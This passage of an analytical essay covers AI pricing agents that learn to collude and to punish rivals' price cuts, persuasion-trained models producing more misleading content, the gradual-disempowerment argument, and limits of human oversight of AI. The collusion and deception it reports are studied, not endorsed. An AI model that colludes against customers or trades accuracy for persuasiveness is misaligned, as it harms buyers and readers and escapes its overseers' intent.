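In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that fairly simple pricing programs can learn to collude. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices, at first largely at random, and keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate, but they still settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and afterwards both returned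 to the high price.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes how such programs raise prices back to their old level. They store too little history to keep track of a punishment, but they learn to match each other's price and then to follow each matched low price with a slightly higher one.

The pricing programs provide stronger evidence of a pursued end than the naming game does. If one seller cuts the high price, its rival responds in a way that makes the cut unprofitable, and the high price returns. In the naming game, by contrast, once enough agents abandon a letter, the rest follow. But the pricing programs learned their response in training and keep using it after training stops, even if it is no longer profitable. The pair, like the thermostat, therefore passes the adaptation test only if the learning counts as part of the system.

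### Language models that set prices

Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, which has limited its use by real firms. Language models can start setting prices immediately. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the kind of market Calvano had used. Each agent had a record of the last 100 periods, notes it had written to itself and instructions to maximise its user's long-run profit. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

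Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 periods. In the first set, they told agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they reminded agents that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets, averaging about 1.69 with the second and substantially more with the first. When the researchers repeated the test of the first set in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, the average was 1.79.

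To find out why prices were high, the researchers returned to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agent then raised its price by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Warnings about price wars in the agents' notes therefore seem to be one cause of the high prices, but a 5 percent effect is small enough that there could be others.

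Results vary greatly with the set-up. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two patient agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 kept prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 percent when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 3 percent with five patient agents.

Lee found that the choice of model also affected how much sellers profited. He ran four-seller markets with the cheapest models from four providers, 20 times for each combination. All-Claude markets captured 79 percent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring, compared with 72 percent for all-Gemini markets and 24 percent for all-DeepSeek markets. All-GPT markets captured none, mostly because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

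In four of the 20 Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, where every agent had happened to start. The sellers there earned less than half what they would have earned by competing, yet in their notes they described the arrangement as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Agents competent at pursuing profit would have left that price. A high price can evidently persist without benefiting the sellers.

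### Whether anyone enforces the high price

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, came closest to running the adaptation test on such markets. They copied a market mid-run and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, for example by 10 percent. Both versions used the same random numbers, so nearly all the differences between them came from the cut. Even a seller that maximizes only its current profit will match 29 to 44 percent of a rival's cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

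When a rival cut its price, Q-learning programs responded with cuts 1.3 times as large, and the rival lost money by cutting. Of nine language models that set prices without extra training, only GPT-5.2 punished a cut, and only two of its eight runs reached cartel-like prices. This casts some doubt on an earlier argument by Fish and colleagues, who inferred punishment partly from agents' prices moving together. Prices also move together when each seller simply chooses the most profitable price given its rival's current one.

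Tran and Yu then trained a small language model in two ways. One version learned to keep its price high by practising against a rival that copied its last price. The other learned to match price cuts by practising against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each version competed against a copy of itself, both pairs could earn nearly the full cartel profit, so nobody could have told them apart from their prices or profits. But the first version ignored price cuts, so a rival that undercut it would have gained. The second could match a cut in full, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10 percent cut unprofitable.

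The first pair's high price is only a stable outcome, and one determined discounter could break it. The second pair would match a discounter's cuts, and the discounter might give up. A regulator would need to know which kind of market it was dealing with, and would have to provoke a price cut to find out. The answer may not carry over to other conditions. In the simulated power market of *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), the other producers clearly punished a forced deviation when demand was low and costs differed widely, but not when demand was medium.

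Another of Tran and Yu's tests changed the currency, multiplying every cost and every customer's willingness to pay by ten. A seller pursuing profit should multiply its price by ten as well. A model that had trained only against copies of itself kept its learned habit of charging its cost plus half a unit. That markup had been close to the best competitive one in the original market, but it was far too small after the change.

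In the markets where sellers punish price cuts, a high price is a means to profit, which the researchers had told every agent to seek. These experiments therefore mostly show agents finding a means that nobody suggested. The sellers' *joint* profit is a better candidate for an unintended end. No agent was told to protect it, yet punishment protects it even from a seller who would gain by cutting its price.

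It is less clear how far the agents would go to keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues limited what one of two agents could see of its competitor's past prices, which makes cheating harder to detect. Prices were then 7 percent above the competitive level, compared with 22 percent without the limit. If the agents had been fully pursuing joint profit, they should have found another way to keep prices up, but they mostly didn't.

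All these markets have a handful of sellers, one product each and no newcomers, so they may not be much like real ones. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied places with two competing stations. According to Lee's summary, profit margins rose after both stations adopted the software, but not when only one did. There was no public list of users, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. They also couldn't make a station cut its price to see how its competitor responded. The study is good evidence that the software raised margins, but it can't show whether the software punishes price cuts.

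### Competing for an audience

Agents can also affect each other by competing for the same readers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated readers, played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. The model then trained on the preferred versions. In the variant shown here, it also learned to predict the readers' comments.

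| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, increased in nine of El and Zou's ten comparisons, even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The gains in persuasiveness extended from simulated readers to people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

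Nobody in this experiment wanted false posts. The training reinforced whatever won readers over, accurate or not. If readers had checked the facts and rejected inaccurate posts, the same procedure would presumably have made the models more careful. Falsehood is a means here, like automated management in Critch's production web, and it should disappear when it no longer wins readers over.

### What the deploying firms intend

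A shopkeeper who lets a language model set her prices may not want to collude with her competitors. She might even ask the model first whether it would collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into a cartel, it said it would not. If she then tells the model to maximise profit, she intends the profit but not any collusion that follows, much as a director can intend a board to act on its votes without intending the plant that results.

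If a seller learns that her profits come from prices that no one dares to cut, and leaves her pricing agent running, she foresees the high prices. If she picks a set-up because it keeps prices high, she intends them as a means to profit. Firms can choose such a set-up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents which saw the rival's past prices and set a new price every period could keep prices well above the competitive level. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and occasionally updated their pricing plan, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

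Competition law generally requires an agreement between firms, so it is hard to apply to the innocent shopkeeper, who hasn't made one. American officials seem unwilling to excuse firms on that ground. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". That is reasonable for a firm that could have tested its software, but testing one agent alone may not reveal much. In Lee's experiments, two Gemini and two Claude agents in the same market captured 92 percent of the possible collusive profit, more than either model achieved among its own copies. A shopkeeper who tested her agent against copies of itself would have underestimated the problem. She usually can't find out which models her competitors use, so someone would have to monitor the whole market.

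## The argument for gradual disempowerment and its critics

A shopkeeper whose pricing agent colludes with rival agents still owns her shop and decides what to do with the profit. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider a society in which AI systems have also taken over most work, decision-making and governance. They argue that people could permanently lose control of such a society even if every AI system followed its instructions.

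Their argument consists of six claims. They call an economy, state or culture "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want.

| Claim | Rests on competition or lock-in? |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will | Neither |
| People keep them aligned by deliberate acts such as voting, and also because these systems need human labour and thought | Neither |
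| If the systems need people less, people will have less influence over them | Neither |
| Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively | Competition |
| Misalignment in one system can make others worse | Partly lock-in |
| If the systems drift far enough together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events | Lock-in, if the loss is to be permanent |

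The argument also depends on the premise that AI will replace people, which Kulveit and colleagues support mainly by appealing to competition.

### A benefit that nobody has to intend

People sometimes steer their society on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues call this explicit alignment. In implicit alignment, the economy as a whole can serve human needs without anyone trying to make it do so. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want their wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work.

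Implicit alignment is therefore a welcome but unintended effect. Like the exhaust from New York's buses, it depends on how the system currently does its job. A firm that no longer needed workers would have no reason to find another way to provide them with an income.

Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit alignment probably matters more than explicit alignment, and that people underrate it because nobody has seen a society without it. The lack of such a society also makes their claim hard to check.

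### From wages to influence

Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. People therefore earn and spend most of the money in the economy. Past machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the rest to people. Someone using a calculator still has to know what to calculate. AI may eventually do the rest as well. If it did nearly every job better and more cheaply, wages would dwindle, and most families would have little to spend.

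Firms would have reasons to automate besides the pressure from faster rivals that Critch described. An AI system can be copied in minutes, while a new employee needs years of training and comes with payroll taxes, a minimum wage and safety rules. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave employers with fewer skilled applicants. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* adds that the first companies and politicians to rely on AI would gain power, so the people best placed to stop the process would have little reason to object to it.

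People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. If output then grows tenfold while labour's share falls to 12 percent, workers receive 120 units, twice as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford necessities, perhaps because automated firms outbid them for land and energy.

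Much depends on who gets the other 88 percent. If it goes to human shareholders and pension funds, people still direct the economy, though probably fewer of them. Christiano argued along these lines against Critch, saying that competition forces firms to produce but doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution might keep people comfortable, but doubt that ownership would preserve their power. They cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution and lost its position to entrepreneurs. The example is less worrying than it seems, because the aristocrats lost power to other people and many of their families stayed rich.

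### What the labour figures show

American workers now receive the smallest share of business output on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Another measure, which leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, has fallen below half. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income.

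AI can't explain most of the fall in labour's share of income. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts labour's share of business income outside farming. That share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. So at least 9 of the 13 points lost since 1960 had been lost by the early 2010s, about a decade before companies could buy today's chatbots. The chart also makes Kulveit and colleagues' claim of a century of stability look too strong, although they used a different measure.

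Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November 2026 that AI had caused "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. He also saw signs that it was replacing some younger and less experienced workers, and evidence that it was adding jobs elsewhere (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). So the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe may have begun for some groups, but the national figures don't yet show it.

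The link between wages and spending is also looser than they suggest. American consumer spending rose from about 61 percent of GDP in 1960 to about 68 percent in 2024, while labour's share fell. Households also spend pensions, benefits, dividends and borrowed money. This is only partly reassuring, because dividends go mostly to the rich, so total spending could stay high while most people had less and less say over what firms make.

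Labour's share also does not measure how badly employers need their workers. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and the contract they later won limits automation. Their pay is a tiny part of the American economy, but very little cargo could move without them.

### States and cultures that need people less

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need made states more responsive. A ruler who wanted productive workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either.

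Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. An automated force might have obeyed. AI could also help a government watch its citizens and break up protests before they grow.

As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how much this matters. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found no such general effect. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. It may therefore matter a great deal whether democratic institutions come before the oil, and most rich countries would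 enter an age of AI with elections and courts already in place.

Another difficulty for the argument is that retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. But they live among workers who expect to retire and who would turn against a government that let their parents go hungry. If hardly anyone worked, nobody would have the leverage that workers now have to protect others.

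The argument about culture starts from the idea that beliefs and customs spread a little like living things, with people as their hosts. Some spread because they help their hosts, as recipes do. Others are harmful, but a belief that ruins its followers eventually has too few left to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this limit would disappear if AI systems did much of the writing, recommending and reading, because a harmful idea could then keep spreading without human followers.

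Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Journalists and users wrote about it, their articles entered the training data of later models, and some of those models now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through public writing. Sydney did little harm, though, and spread only because it fascinated many people who wrote about it.

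### How losses spread

Economies, states and cultures often keep each other in check, as when a government regulates an industry. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same connections can spread harm from one system to another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same, and favourable laws would bring them more profit to spend on influence.

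Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the government for income, and the government depends on the companies for revenue. If the government later cut the payments, people couldn't pressure it by threatening to withhold taxes, because they would no longer be paying any. Similarly, if a country restricted AI-made culture to protect its citizens, they would have to trust the government to decide what they may read.

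These examples show how a loss could spread, but not how often it would. Governments have also used their power against industries, and smoking rates in many rich countries have fallen by more than half since the 1960s despite the tobacco companies' money. Whether harm spreads faster than it is corrected depends on the particular laws and companies, and Kulveit and colleagues offer no estimate.

### Whether the argument needs systems with ends

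Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose their influence because individuals and institutions follow local incentives, even without deliberate action by AI. As in Critch's production web, the loss would be a side effect that nobody seeks, although lock-in might make it stable. For the argument to work, systems must stop serving human ends, but they need not have ends of their own.

Firms' pursuit of profit still affects how hard the loss would be to prevent. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand authority to AI if the rewards are large enough, even where the law forbids it.

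In the argument's most extreme scenario, a state seeks only its own survival and treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat. Such a state would be pursuing an end, but this is the scenario the argument supports least. The argument explains why the state would face fewer obstacles, with much less on where its aim would come from. The aim could come from rulers who want to stay in power, but then somebody would intend the result.

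Competition may explain why AI would replace people, and lock-in may explain why they couldn't easily return, but neither explains why an institution that no longer needs people would stop serving them. That step depends on the claim that institutions have served people mainly because they needed them, which is the most important premise in the argument and the one with the least direct evidence. Hospices look after patients who will never work again, and courts protect people who pay no taxes. Institutions might likewise go on serving people because of law, habit or conviction. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that workers and taxpayers fund hospices and courts, and that people abandon their convictions when acting on them requires giving up enough.

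### Jedlička's objections

In his August 2026 critique, Jedlička examines this scenario together with one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In her accumulative scenario, AI causes many smaller harms, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Together they weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. For example, people who no longer trusted official announcements might ignore them during an attack on the power grid. The society that Kulveit and colleagues describe, by contrast, could run smoothly and grow richer while people lost their say in it.

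Jedlička thinks both scenarios extend current technical and economic trends while assuming that people's attitudes will stay the same. He calls this determinism of method, because it can affect a forecast even if the forecaster believes in human choice. He wants scenarios to include feedback that slows or reverses a change, such as layoffs leading to protests and then to new laws.

The first source of such feedback is interpretation. If depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička argues that the response to AI will likewise depend on what people think it is doing. If workers blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management, politicians will still face demands to restrict AI. If many people believe a forecast of disempowerment, their response might even prevent it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a public response strong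 enough to redirect AI's development, and thinks it could come before any major technical breakthrough.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider interpretation to some extent. In their scenario, people give up training for jobs they expect AI to take, which is a self-fulfilling prophecy like the bank run. But this example supports Jedlička's complaint, because the feedback again only makes matters worse.

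Jedlička also expects people to organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly educated and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and a movement of people who have lost work or independence to it.

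This history doesn't clearly favour him. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent some 12,000 troops against the textile workers, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had little lasting effect. His loyalists could also make matters worse, since people whose livelihoods depend on AI would defend it, as the owners and engineers of power grids defended the grids. More recent events support his view better. The dockworkers and screenwriters won limits on automation, and American voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot in November 2026.

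Jedlička's last main objection is that political systems differ. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss, but he expects AI to spread at different speeds. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. These differences make a single worldwide path less likely, but they don't all protect ordinary people. China's Communist Party can restrain AI companies, for example, but it can also use AI to control its citizens.

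Kulveit and colleagues answer, much as Critch does, that cautious countries may fall behind. The countries with the strongest economies would then be those whose people have the least influence. How likely this is depends on how much caution slows growth, which nobody has measured.

### Whether people could still resist

Jedlička's claim that the scenario includes no restraining feedback is too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, elections, regulation and revolution. They would reply that AI weakens these means of resistance. If people did all the work in an industry and half of them went on strike, output would fall by about half. If AI did 90 percent of the work, the same strike would cut output by only about 5 percent. A boycott by people with little money would hardly hurt a company that sells mainly to other automated companies. A government with automated police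 wouldn't have to worry about officers who sympathised with the crowd.

Workers' leverage may not decline smoothly. As the dockworkers showed, a few people can stop a largely mechanised business if nothing moves without them. Partial automation could even strengthen the workers who remain, until AI can do their jobs too and their leverage suddenly disappears. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages similarly rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

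If events followed this pattern, people would have the most power to object early on, when they had the least reason to. Workers with rising wages are unlikely to risk them over a danger that may be twenty years away. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, except that people might recognize the danger in time but lack the power to act on it. Jedlička allows that the scenario could run for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it. Automated surveillance and policing would make that kind of resistance the most difficult, so his case is much stronger if opposition starts early.

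*Memetic Capture* (2026) raises a different problem for him. People can see that they have lost a job or a vote, but AI-made culture might change what they want, and then they wouldn't feel they had lost anything. This is possible, but the argument is dangerous to rely on because any contented population could count as evidence of capture. Values also change for good reasons, as they did when people turned against slavery. Researchers could look for better evidence by comparing communities that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't, before the latter become too rare to study.

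Institutions might also lose the ability to manage without AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that keep moving staff from long-term planning to the latest crisis and hand more decisions to AI. Eventually they have too few experts left to challenge it, and rebuilding that expertise costs more than anyone will pay. In Sahoo's simulation this takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some standard safeguards. These figures come from the model's assumptions rather than the history of any real government, so they deserve little weight. The mechanism is still plausible, since a tax agency that dismissed its last inspectors would need years to train new ones.

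AI could also help workers and citizens. 80,000 Hours notes that some people expect advanced AI to help humanity through these problems if humanity avoids the other dangers. A union could use it to find the weak point in a company's supply chain, and a citizens' group could use it to read a 2,000-page bill. Whether this would offset the AI that companies and governments use would depend partly on who could afford the better systems.

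### Disempowerment in real conversations

Researchers can study how people use AI now, though they can't yet observe a society that no longer needs people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

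The researchers looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. To protect privacy, they used AI models to read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

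Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those on software. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and came back for the next one.

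Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that risky conversations had actually harmed users. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some users in the second group said that a message they had sent "wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

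Users gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they had apparently come to believe something false. But they gave lower ratings than average when they had acted against their own values, and they often obviously regretted it. The high ratings support the fear that people may welcome a loss of independence, while the low ones support Jedlička, since people did object once they noticed the consequences.

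In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude's behaviour may have changed, users may have begun to confide in it more, or different kinds of people may have been leaving ratings.

The method is also limited to one company's chatbot, and it rates each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over months. Its percentages are rough, too. The main rating model came within one level of the human rating in over 95 percent of test cases, but on a four-level scale, a model that called everything "mild" would do the same in every case that humans didn't rate "severe".

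The study also measures something much smaller than the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A man who lets Claude write his love letters can still vote, strike and spend his wages. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two could be linked through work, where people who rely on AI may outcompete those who don't, even if their work reflects their own values less well. That may happen, but most of the risky conversations they describe concerned private life. The study is good evidence that some people willingly hand over personal judgements, but it offers little evidence about whether institutions will stop needing people.

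### What determinists and constructivists should expect

A determinist who, like Dafoe, explains history by military and economic competition has good reason to expect AI to replace much human work. The same theory gives less support to the idea that institutions will then abandon people. An army that keeps its horses when others have tanks is at a disadvantage, but a country that pays pensions is at a disadvantage only if they cost enough to weaken it. In an economy ten times richer, keeping everyone comfortable might take a small share of output. A determinist should worry more about slow human decisions in war and business, because they could be a serious handicap at any level of wealth.

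Constructivists should reject the claim that the outcome is inevitable, but they have their own reason to worry about it. If AI leaves most people with nothing to offer that others need, social groups could still argue and organise, but refusing to cooperate would achieve much less. Constructivists should therefore care greatly about the rules people secure while employers and governments still need their cooperation. The rules that the dockworkers and screenwriters won are small examples.

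The determinist view also implies that most countries that limit automation in their companies, police and tax offices will relax the limits within a couple of decades or fall behind countries without them. Constructivists would instead expect some to keep the limits despite drawbacks that their voters are willing to accept, much as several European cities kept their trams.

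## Whether people can oversee AI deployment as a whole

A country that limits automation needs people who can tell whether the limits are working. Under most rules on human oversight of AI, a person checks one decision or one system. A bank might have a loan officer review a mortgage application that its AI system has refused, or test the whole system for errors and bias and switch it off if it does badly. Overseeing AI deployment as a whole would mean watching what every lender's system does and how the systems affect one another.

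Checks on decisions and systems can succeed while nobody notices what the decisions add up to. Suppose house prices in a town fall by 5 percent after a factory closes. Borrowers there are now more likely to end up owing more than their homes are worth, so each bank's system sensibly refuses more of them. Fewer people can buy, and prices fall again. If every fall of 1 percent leads to enough refusals to cause a further fall of 0.8 percent, the total fall is:

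5 + 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.8) = 25 percent

A loan officer who opened any of the files would find the refusal justified, because prices were falling. Each bank's tests would show its system was accurate, partly because the refusals helped its forecasts come true. Human loan officers can start the same spiral, but they work more slowly and disagree more often, so a buyer refused by one bank has a better chance at another.

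If Kulveit and colleagues are right that economies have served people largely because they depended on human labour, overseeing AI deployment as a whole will matter more as AI replaces that labour. People would then have to work deliberately to keep economies serving them, which used to happen without anyone planning it.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that banks use to judge who is creditworthy or employers use to sort job applications. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.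 Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with enough training and authority. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the Act leaves unclear how much overseers must understand.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that July. They explained in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those in credit and employment, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, a legal news service. Systems built into products such as medical devices follow on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade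 body for leasing companies.

Article 14 covers one system at a time, but other parts of the Act are broader. Developers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess "systemic" risks. But each company reports only on its own product, so in the town with falling house prices, each supplier would see only its own customers' refusals.

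### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding test. They set two conditions to clarify "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A weapon that tracked its commander's reasons would hold fire if the target turned out to be a hospital. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

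Tracking, like the adaptation test, requires the system to act differently when circumstances change, but it also requires the system to respond to the right reasons. A pair of pricing agents that punish each other's price cuts may adapt very well without responding to any reason their customers have.

In the town, every bank's system tracks the bank's reason for caution, which is to avoid bad loans, and a manager at each bank can answer for its refusals. So each system could meet both conditions. Nearly everyone also has a reason to avoid a slump, but the lenders as a group don't respond to it, and nobody can answer for the slump, which is the problem of many hands again.

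After the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that had each seemed safe failed together, the United States and the European Union both set up bodies to watch for risks to the financial system as a whole. No body yet has a similar task for AI across an economy.

### Reviewing ten million decisions

It might seem that enough reviewers could solve the problem. Suppose AI systems in a country make 10 million decisions a day about loans, jobs and insurance claims, and a person needs two minutes to review each one:

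10,000,000 × 2 minutes = 20,000,000 minutes ≈ 333,000 hours

333,000 hours / 8 hours per shift ≈ 41,700 people

A large country could hire that many people, but it would need ten times as many if the number of decisions grew tenfold. Reviewing a random sample is far cheaper. About four people could check 1,000 decisions a day. If 1 percent of all decisions are wrong, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

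1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points

The estimated error rate from the sample would therefore usually fall between about 0.4 and 1.6 percent. That is precise enough to reveal a problem, since a 1 percent error rate means 100,000 bad decisions a day.

Sampling works less well for rare errors. If a system makes 10 million decisions a day and one in 100,000 does serious harm, it harms 100 people a day, but a sample of 1,000 decisions has only about a 1 percent chance of including any of them. A larger sample also can't correct for errors that reviewers miss. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong and reviewers notice only half of the errors, they will report a rate of about 0.5 percent however many decisions they check.

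Random sampling of files cannot detect harm that comes only from how decisions combine. Reviewers could examine every mortgage refusal in the town and find each one justified. To notice the spiral, they would need to see monthly refusals in each town next to house prices. This takes a small table rather than 41,700 reviewers, but somebody has to collect the figures from every bank and know which ones to compare.

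### How well people review machines

In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight can make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to first show evidence that their form of oversight works.

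Green wrote before chatbots became common, but later research gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two did alone. Pairs tended to improve on the better partner's performance when that partner was the person, but to fall short of it when it was the AI. This is worrying for oversight because AI keeps improving. However, the pairs did better than people working alone, and the experiments mostly measured everyday accuracy rather than whether a person would catch a rare disaster.

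Working with AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI were afterwards worse at reading code, finding bugs and understanding the concepts than those who didn't, and on average they weren't significantly faster.

The most detailed evidence from a workplace comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal for engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to code) they completed with AI's help. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

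| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of changes had tripled, people were still commenting on more changes than before. But the number that nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 percent of the old total to 32 percent of the new one.

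The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed about the same, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They had no measure of outages or of how hard the new code would be to maintain, and they studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. The company may have been right to review less. But if it was wrong, it wouldn't have learned this from its target, because the target counted completed changes and those rose as planned.

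Adding more reviewers doesn't help if each of them relies on the others. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly produced. Many Koreans thought the promotion mocked the country's democracy movement, and the company fired its chief executive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

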